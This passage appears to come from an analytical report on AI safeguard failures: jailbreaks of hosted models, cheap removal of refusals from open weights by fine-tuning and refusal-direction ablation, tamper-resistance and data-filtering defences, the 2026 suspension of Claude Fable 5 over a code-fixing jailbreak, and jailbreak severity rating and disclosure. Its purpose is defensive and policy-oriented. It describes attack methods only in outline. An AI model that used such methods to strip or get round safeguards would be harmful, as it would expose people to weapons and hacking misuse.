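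That advantage disappears if the number of users stays constant, and it reverses if a single answer is enough. Fast repair also has to block reworded versions of the technique. Otherwise the number of users never drops back to one, and the six-day limit has little effect.

The third row is also optimistic because an attacker can keep the answers from one breach and continue during the next. Over a year, attackers get 72 days of access to the first service in total. Rapid repair protects against a slow project only if the interruptions make the attacker lose real progress, or if the developer uses them to find and close the attacker's accounts.

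## Model weights that have been published or stolen

Classifiers, monitoring, account bans and later repairs all work through the developer's servers, so they don't protect a model when someone who has the weights runs it on their own machines. If the developer retrains the model after a breach, anyone who kept the old weights still has the old model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls external safeguards such as content filters trivial to disable on open models. Only the safeguards trained into the weights remain, and anyone who has the weights can change those too.

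In the earlier forum example, 500 people with a jailbreak got 54,000 harmful answers in 30 days. If the model's weights had been public, the same people would have got 657,000 in a year, and the developer could not have stopped them. Struppek and colleagues warn of this risk with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. A breach of a hosted model, which people use through the developer's servers, can also do permanent harm, but the developer can usually repair the safeguard afterwards.

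The size of the largest models still provides some protection. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, it needs about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people will therefore use it through a hosting company, which can add its own classifiers and close accounts. A well-funded group can rent the hardware instead, and smaller models run on a laptop.

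### Publication and theft

A developer that publishes weights chooses the date, can test the model beforehand and knows that anyone may have a copy from then on. After a theft, the developer may not know who has the weights, or even that they were stolen. A government that steals weights may keep them secret, which limits how many people can misuse the model. If the thief posts them online, the effect is much the same as publication.

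A stolen model may be more dangerous than a published one. A company that plans to publish a model's weights has a reason to limit what the model can do, while a company that plans to host the model itself can keep dangerous abilities and rely on classifiers to control them. A thief who took the weights of Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, would get its full hacking ability without the classifiers.

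Neither publication nor theft can be reversed. A court can order a website to take a file down, but it can't establish that nobody kept a copy, as the film studios learned with DeCSS. The developer can't disable copied weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card, because every card payment goes through the bank, while weights work without any contact with the developer.

Some researchers hope to make models depend on an authorisation that the developer could revoke. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes early proposals to encrypt a model's parameters so that it runs only after an authorised decryption step. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. It might also fail the way DVD encryption did, because anyone who extracted the decrypted weights from one machine could share them with everybody.

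### How cheaply the refusals come off

Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, so an attacker with the weights has little to rebuild. Attackers often fine-tune the model, training it further on a relatively small set of examples. *Kimi K2.5*, a summary of an independent evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, reports that a red-teamer cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing. The model kept its core abilities.

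Ten hours is short enough that altered copies could appear within days of a release, but there is less evidence about how soon they usually do. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites an "uncensored" version of a small DeepSeek model that was available within about seven months of the original's release. By July 2026 such copies were common enough for the organisation Tech Against Terrorism to include them in a benchmark. CTC Sentinel (2026) reported that these copies had almost no guardrails left.

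Only one person has to alter the weights. Once somebody posts an altered copy, others can download it, so the first successful alteration carries over almost completely to other users, even if most of them would never have had the skill or the wish to do it themselves.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from hosted models too. Many providers let customers fine-tune models on their servers, and researchers have stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, as well as from the open model Llama 2. That is a good reason to screen customers' training data. But the provider still holds the altered model, so it can run classifiers on the answers and delete that copy when it discovers the safeguards are gone.

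### Training a model to resist retraining

Developers could make the failure more gradual if altering a model took more work. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to achieve this with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each step, the software simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and measures how harmful the result is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training minimises

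*a* × harm after a simulated attack + *b* × loss of ordinary ability,

where *a* and *b* set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, the best solution would be to fill the model with noise, which is perfectly safe and useless.

The results depend heavily on how the software measures harm. When the team trained the model to maximize the simulated attacker's errors, the errors rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, the team got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about its next word, which eventually blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

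Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some that had broken earlier versions. They reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which is one update to the weights. They assumed that the attacker would not spend a large share of the original training cost, and they did not test jailbreak prompts.

Two groups later found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cited these findings in *Deep Ignorance* and left TAR out of their own comparison because the method was expensive and delicate.

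An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, erased the refusal direction from Llama models with eight billion parameters. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 85% in an ordinary model and from 5% to 26% in a model with TAR. TAR clearly helped there, but on another set the TAR model's rate rose from 4% to over 60%. A different defence, designed to make a model lose its general abilities when someone fine-tunes it for harm, had little chance to work because nobody fine-tuned the model. The rate for that model rose from 2% to 73% on the first set.

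These rates favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the alteration and counted a request as answered if any succeeded. Still, ten versions chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. The team's countermeasure reduced the success of these attacks by only 10% to 20%.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which should be harder than getting it to stop refusing. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used two filters to remove that text. Both filters kept any document with fewer than two terms from a list that included "pathogen", which was more than 90% of documents. The stricter filter removed all the rest. The milder one, used only in the final phase of training,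 passed the rest to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects. They scored much lower on a multiple-choice test of specialist biology, used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and close to chance when they couldn't compare the answer options.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards that the team had added to other models after training.

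O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. They think the real obstacle is good training text, since the documents and test questions they used had cost another team over $200,000 to produce. But if one group publishes such text, or a model trained on it, later attackers don't have to pay to produce it.

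In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the resistance came from something other than missing knowledge. They rescaled some of the numbers in the same models, which changed how quickly further training works but left every answer the same. The table shows accuracy after a short attack of 293 steps.

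| Model | Questions used in the attack | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. The results on new questions suggest a more moderate conclusion. New questions are a better test of recovered knowledge because a model can memorise the ones it trains on, and on new questions the rescaled model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, compared with about 15 before rescaling. Those six points are uncertain because each attack was run only three times. The experiment does establish that slow recovery under one attack doesn't guarantee slow recovery under another.

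A simpler weakness of filtering is that someone can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up what it wasn't trained on. They note that a person who can find the document could also read it without the model. That is reassuring for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires someone to understand and combine hundreds of papers.

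Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it processes a dangerous subject. Models with this safeguard failed the questions even when given the abstract. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. It works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak afterwards. Hacking may be harder to filter because it depends on the same programming knowledge that makes a model useful. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, cut hacking data before releasing the weights. A few lines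 of text can get past almost all of that model's refusals, so any ability it really lacks is probably better protection than its refusals are.

### Delaying a step that nobody can reverse

Waiting to publish a model's weights is valuable because the developer can still publish them later but can't take them back once they are out. Suppose publishing a model would bring 10 units of benefit a month, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would cause 1,000 units of harm. Three months of testing would forgo 30 units of benefit. If the tests were certain to find the danger, they would avoid an expected loss of 50 units and be worth the wait. If they had only a 50% chance of finding it, they would avoid an expected loss of 25 units, which is less than the benefit forgone.

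The value of a delay therefore depends on the tests, which for open models should include deliberately trying to make the model more dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported doing this through fine-tuning before release.

In a staged release, a developer first hosts the model, may then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publishes them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making each stage depend on demonstrated safety and on how well society has prepared. Sharing the weights with researchers is already partly irreversible. If 50 groups each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%.

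Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted model for a short time before Moonshot released its weights. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model became available on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released them. Eleven days is enough time for a preliminary test, but hardly enough to retrain a model of that size if the test goes badly.

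Security against theft also protects a model only temporarily, because a stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until an open model can do the same things. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each month of losing the weights of its newest model, and open models catch up after six months. The chance of losing any one model while it is still ahead is then about 6%. But the company keeps training new models, so over three years it has about a 30% chance of losing at least one while it is still ahead.

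### The case for publishing weights

People who have the weights can adapt a model and use it without sending private data to another company. A hospital, for example, could analyse patient records on its own machines. The developer can't withdraw the model or change it without notice, which protects honest users even though it also prevents repairs. Open weights also spread power and help safety research. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction only because they could look inside the models.

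Developers also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing a strong model can expand a smaller company's influence even when the company lacks the chips to serve every user. US export controls make publishing more attractive to Chinese companies, which have less computing power of their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but it identifies highly motivated attackers as a concern. It adds that these attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where monitoring would make the search harder. Publishing a model's weights can therefore also weaken the safeguards on closed models.

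Much of this disagreement depends on which model a developer would publish. If an equally capable open model already exists, another adds little danger, and most of the benefits for privacy and research don't require the latest abilities. The decision is hardest for a developer who would be the first to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability. A competitor may publish a similar model a few months later, but those months can still help the people who have to defend against it.

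### Preparing for models without safeguards

Even if every safeguard on the leading closed models worked perfectly, open models would reach the same abilities some months later, and somebody would remove their refusals. From then on, safety would depend on how well the targets of attacks could defend themselves. On this argument, safeguards on leading models give defenders time, and their value depends on how defenders use it.

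UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute concluded that defenders have "a short window to prepare" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

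Individual tasks vary widely around the average. In tests on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Closed models may therefore stay ahead for longer on the hardest attacks, and companies may continue to reduce dangerous abilities in the models they publish.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favour a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on how developers build and release dangerous abilities.

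The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives examples: protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures against biological threats, and help with cyber defence for organisations that can't afford much of their own. These measures work whether an attacker used a published model, a stolen one or no AI at all. They also keep working after every safeguard on a model has failed, so they serve as a backup that shares few causes of failure with those safeguards.

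Kapoor and colleagues' case is in some tension with their other argument, that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If so, defences that depend on hospitals, utilities and governments will be slow to arrive, while a small criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon. With a few months' warning, a software company may be able to fix a flaw, but nobody can install air cleaning in most public buildings in that time. Their case supports starting on these defences early more strongly than it supports giving up the months that safeguards and delayed releases provide.

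Those months help some countries more than others. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* argues that most of the developing world lacks the institutions to adapt to powerful, unsecured AI systems by 2030, so better defences in the countries that build the models do not excuse careless releases. Published weights are available in every country on the same day, including those that had no say in the decision.

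## Loss of trust after a breach and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can take a hosted model offline in an evening, and a government can order it to. A breach can therefore have further effects that don't depend on attackers. People who hear about it may stop trusting the whole safeguard, including the parts that still work, and their reaction can do more harm than the breach itself. In June 2026, such a reaction took Anthropic's newest model off the market for more than two weeks, over a jailbreak not known to have harmed anyone.

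### How much trust a breach should cost

A large loss of trust is warranted when a breach reveals a general flaw. A jailbreak may work because a classifier misjudges one kind of borderline request, in which case its other judgements are as good as they were the day before. If it works because the classifier is easy to fool about almost anything, everything the classifier guards is exposed. Outsiders rarely know which is true at first, but the finding gives them some evidence. By Bayes' rule,

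odds of a general flaw afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the finding with a general flaw ÷ chance of the finding without one).

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model's safeguards have a general flaw, and someone reports a narrow jailbreak in the first week. If this would happen 95% of the time with a general flaw and 80% of the time without one, since even good safeguards have narrow weaknesses, the official's estimate should rise only to about 12%. A universal jailbreak might turn up in the first week 50% of the time with a general flaw but only 2% of the time without one. If the report were of a universal jailbreak instead, the estimate should rise from 10% to about 74%.

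These invented figures don't account for how easily someone found the jailbreak. A jailbreak that worked on the first try is more worrying than one that took a month to find, because there may be other easy ones. The developer's warnings also affect how people react. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had repeatedly said models like Mythos had hacking skills too dangerous for the general public. An official who heard that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards could reasonably fear that those skills were now available to anyone, even though a narrow jailbreak might expose hardly any of them.

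### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use, for defensive work. By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Nolan. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' models raised similar concerns.

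On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

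The two sides describe the hours before the order differently. An official told Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also said the administration had acted reluctantly, and he denied any link to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

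Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's executives could be reached. An official told Fox Business that the company had described Amodei as unreachable at a wellness retreat (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

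The more important disagreement is about the evidence. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a White House official said the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency, and that officials felt they had "proof". On the evening of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that other public models could find them too, but officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous abilities.

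Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view that the breach was narrow. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5's results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, examined the jailbreak independently. She found it easy to carry out but judged that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’*. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in its July tests, but Anthropic had updated its classifier by then.

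None of this fully answers the officials' concern. Weaker models could also find what Amazon's researchers happened to find, but somebody else might have used the same technique on harder code. The best test would have been to try the technique on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 could find.

The jailbreak also doesn't fully explain the order. Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a way around Fable 5's classifiers revealed little about Mythos 5. Americans can also use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials were worried that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, which is a better fit for an export control. If that worry was an important reason for the order, officials were responding partly to a suspected failure of access control, which improving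 Fable 5's classifiers could not fix.

### The return and its price

Over the following weekend Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the retrained classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false positives.

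Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report any malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Most of these commitments have little to do with one jailbreak, which suggests that repairing the classifier was only part of regaining the government's trust.

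Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, about five times as long as it had been available. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which kept working, but they had learned that a model they relied on could disappear in one evening for reasons nobody had explained to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses also had to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality.

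Even some people who favour export controls criticised the order. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California research institute, called it "not well thought-out" because it stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

OpenAI faced restrictions too. At the government's request, it delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and at first offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The government may have had reasons for the request other than the events at Anthropic. If those events contributed, the loss of trust had spread to a company whose safeguards were not the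 subject of the Amazon report.

### The case for acting before the facts are clear

Officials could not wait for a full investigation, because a serious jailbreak does its damage while people are still studying it. Let *p* be the chance that a reported jailbreak is serious, *H* the harm that a serious one would do each day, and *C* the daily cost of taking the model offline. Withdrawing it is worthwhile while

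*p* × *H* > *C*.

Officials can be right to withdraw a model quickly and then restore it quickly. Suppose *H* is 50 and *C* is 1, so the break-even chance is 2%. If officials think there is a 10% chance that the jailbreak is serious, leaving the model online has an expected loss of 5 a day, which is more than *C*, so they should withdraw it. If two days of testing lower the chance to 1%, the expected loss falls to 0.5 a day, and they should restore it.

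The start of the suspension is therefore easier to defend than its length. On the first evening, officials had a credible report from a company that knew the model well and an assurance from the developer, which had an obvious interest in keeping the model online. A government laboratory could probably have tested the developer's claim about weaker models within days. Some observers who considered the jailbreak minor still favoured taking the model down. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that there had been no jailbreak but maintained that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5.

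Withdrawal can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. Mythos 5's partners were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and they lost their best tool for that work for two weeks. A fair estimate of *C* has to include the attacks the partners might have prevented if they had kept access.

Repeated suspensions would also do more harm than a single one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but the arithmetic supports its argument. If somebody reported a narrow jailbreak every month and each one took a model offline for 18 days, the model would be unavailable more than half the time.

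### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. In early July, Anthropic published a draft standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
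|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak gives expert-level help that could have severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

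The sum of the scores places a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. If each were five times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

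Assessors can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a narrow jailbreak that uncovers a critical flaw in widely used software, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that combines with other known ones to make each more dangerous. The rule makes it harder for a company to avoid an embarrassing score.

If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, scoring stops and the finding is informational, however broad or easy the technique is. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

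### Would the scale have changed the decision in June?

According to Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models, so it would have rated CJS-0. But officials heard essentially that argument on 12 June and rejected it. They disagreed with the company about the capability gain, and the scale cannot settle that disagreement because it takes capability gain as an input. The total also depends heavily on this input, because even one point for capability gain would have made the technique's ease of use and wide publicity count too.

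The result therefore depends on who does the scoring, and the draft does not assign that job to an independent body. The rule against lowering scores does not help if the first score is too low. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the scale but point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to understate what testers find. The paper proposes letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

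The moving baseline makes sense for a single jailbreak but may have bad effects across the industry. Suppose five companies' models can all give the same dangerous help once jailbroken. Each jailbreak then rates CJS-0, because attackers can get the same help from the other four models. No company has an urgent reason to repair its model, even though attackers would lose the help if all five did. A careless developer can also lower the scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models by releasing a capable model with weak safeguards.

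The scale would probably not have prevented the suspension, especially if officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, which the scale doesn't cover. But it might have shortened the suspension. If both sides had agreed in advance to compare the jailbroken model with weaker ones, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have started that comparison the next morning.

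The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal, which Ferreira covered in November, has criteria close to three of Anthropic's four and is modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers what the security industry has learned from two decades of such scores. CVSS rates how bad a flaw could be, so the industry later added EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide what to do about it. The CJS scale combines some of all three in one number, so two jailbreaks with the same score may need different responses, for example if one is powerful but secret and the other is weaker but already widely shared on forums.

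A shared scale also helps less if the government privately uses a different standard. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models but did not publish it. Without access to it, outsiders have little way to judge whether the next suspension is consistent with the last.

### Steps short of withdrawal

Fable 5 went from full public access to none because nobody had prepared a smaller step that would satisfy the order. *Deployment Corrections* (Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, 2023) recommends that developers prepare a range of responses for models that prove dangerous after release, from limits on some users or functions to complete removal. It also advises developers to keep control over access to their models and to make sure in advance that customers accept such measures. The table applies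 this approach to Fable 5.

| Response | How it could have worked in June | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict functions | Send all security-related coding requests to a weaker model | Something has to recognise those requests |
| Restrict users | Keep access only for organisations that Anthropic had already vetted | Most ordinary users lose access |
| Restrict speed | Limit how many requests each account can make per day | One answer may be enough to do harm |
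| Withdraw the model | Take it offline for everyone | Harmless and defensive uses stop too |

Restricting functions would have disrupted far less use than withdrawing the model. If security-related coding made up 5% of Fable 5's use, blocking it for 18 days would have lost about as much use as taking the whole model offline for one day. But the developer would normally use a classifier to recognise such requests, and a classifier has just failed. Relying on one is still reasonable after a narrow jailbreak, when it recognises most of the subject. After a universal jailbreak, the developer needs a restriction that works regardless of what the request says, such as switching off the model's tools or closing access to unvetted accounts.

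A developer can restrict a model to certain users only if it has already collected information about who they are. The June order applied to foreign nationals, and it led to a complete withdrawal only because Anthropic could not tell which users they were. Mythos 5 returned more gradually because its users were a small number of known organisations, and the government could approve some of them four days before it lifted the controls. Identity checks reduce privacy and make access harder, but without them a developer has fewer choices in an emergency.

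A developer can also respond before release, when no customers depend on the model yet. In November, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay is more than twice as long as the June suspension, but it probably disrupts customers less because they can plan around it.

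### What developers have to report

The government learned the news about Fable 5 in a conversation between executives and officials. Incident-reporting laws provide a more orderly route, but they mostly cover worse events. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

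A narrow jailbreak that has harmed nobody would probably not count under either law. A duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm regulators with minor findings. But without that duty, officials may first hear about a technique from the press or a rival company and lack the tests they need to judge it.

Anthropic has promised to fill part of this gap voluntarily. The company says it will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It also says it will give government partners earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. The word "significant" leaves the company much discretion, so a published threshold, such as every jailbreak rated CJS-2 or higher, would strengthen the promise.

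### Who should hear about a jailbreak

Publishing a jailbreak before the developer can fix it makes the technique available to everyone. Reporting it privately avoids this, but researchers often have nowhere suitable to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the company that is now SpaceXAI, with evidence that the jailbreak produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

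Where companies do have a route for reporting jailbreaks, it often requires researchers to stay silent permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic both make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements for jailbreaks related to biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks doesn't pay, but it is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, so the government's reaction seems to have improved disclosure even if it was out of proportion to the jailbreak.

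Secrecy between companies can prolong a breach. Suppose a jailbreak works on four companies' models. A researcher tells one company, which repairs its model in six days, but an agreement bars the researcher from telling the other three, which each take 30 days to discover and repair the problem. The total exposure is 6 + 3 × 30 = 96 company-days. If the researcher had told all four at the start and each had repaired its model in six days, the total would have been 24.

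Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much a breach should reduce their trust. Moussouris could assess the Fable 5 jailbreak because details of it had got out. If all the evidence had stayed with Anthropic and the government, the public would have had to take the word of either a company that wanted its model restored or the officials who had just banned it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise based on a practice in software security, where researchers traditionally gave a company a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it. An independent clearinghouse would receive jailbreaks, rate them, and notify all affected companies and the relevant authorities at the same time. After a limited period, researchers could describe their work in general terms, but harmful answers and full prompts would stay confidential. The clearinghouse would also publish how often and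 how badly each model failed, and how long the repairs took. In July several universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which already handles such reports for software.

Keeping the full prompts confidential matters more for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. An update usually removes a software flaw, but a reworded jailbreak may work after a repair, and the original may still work on published models that nobody can update. The clearinghouse would become an attractive target, since a thief who broke in could take working jailbreaks for every major model at once. It could reduce that risk by deleting the prompts once the affected companies had added them to their own tests, and keeping only the ratings and dates.
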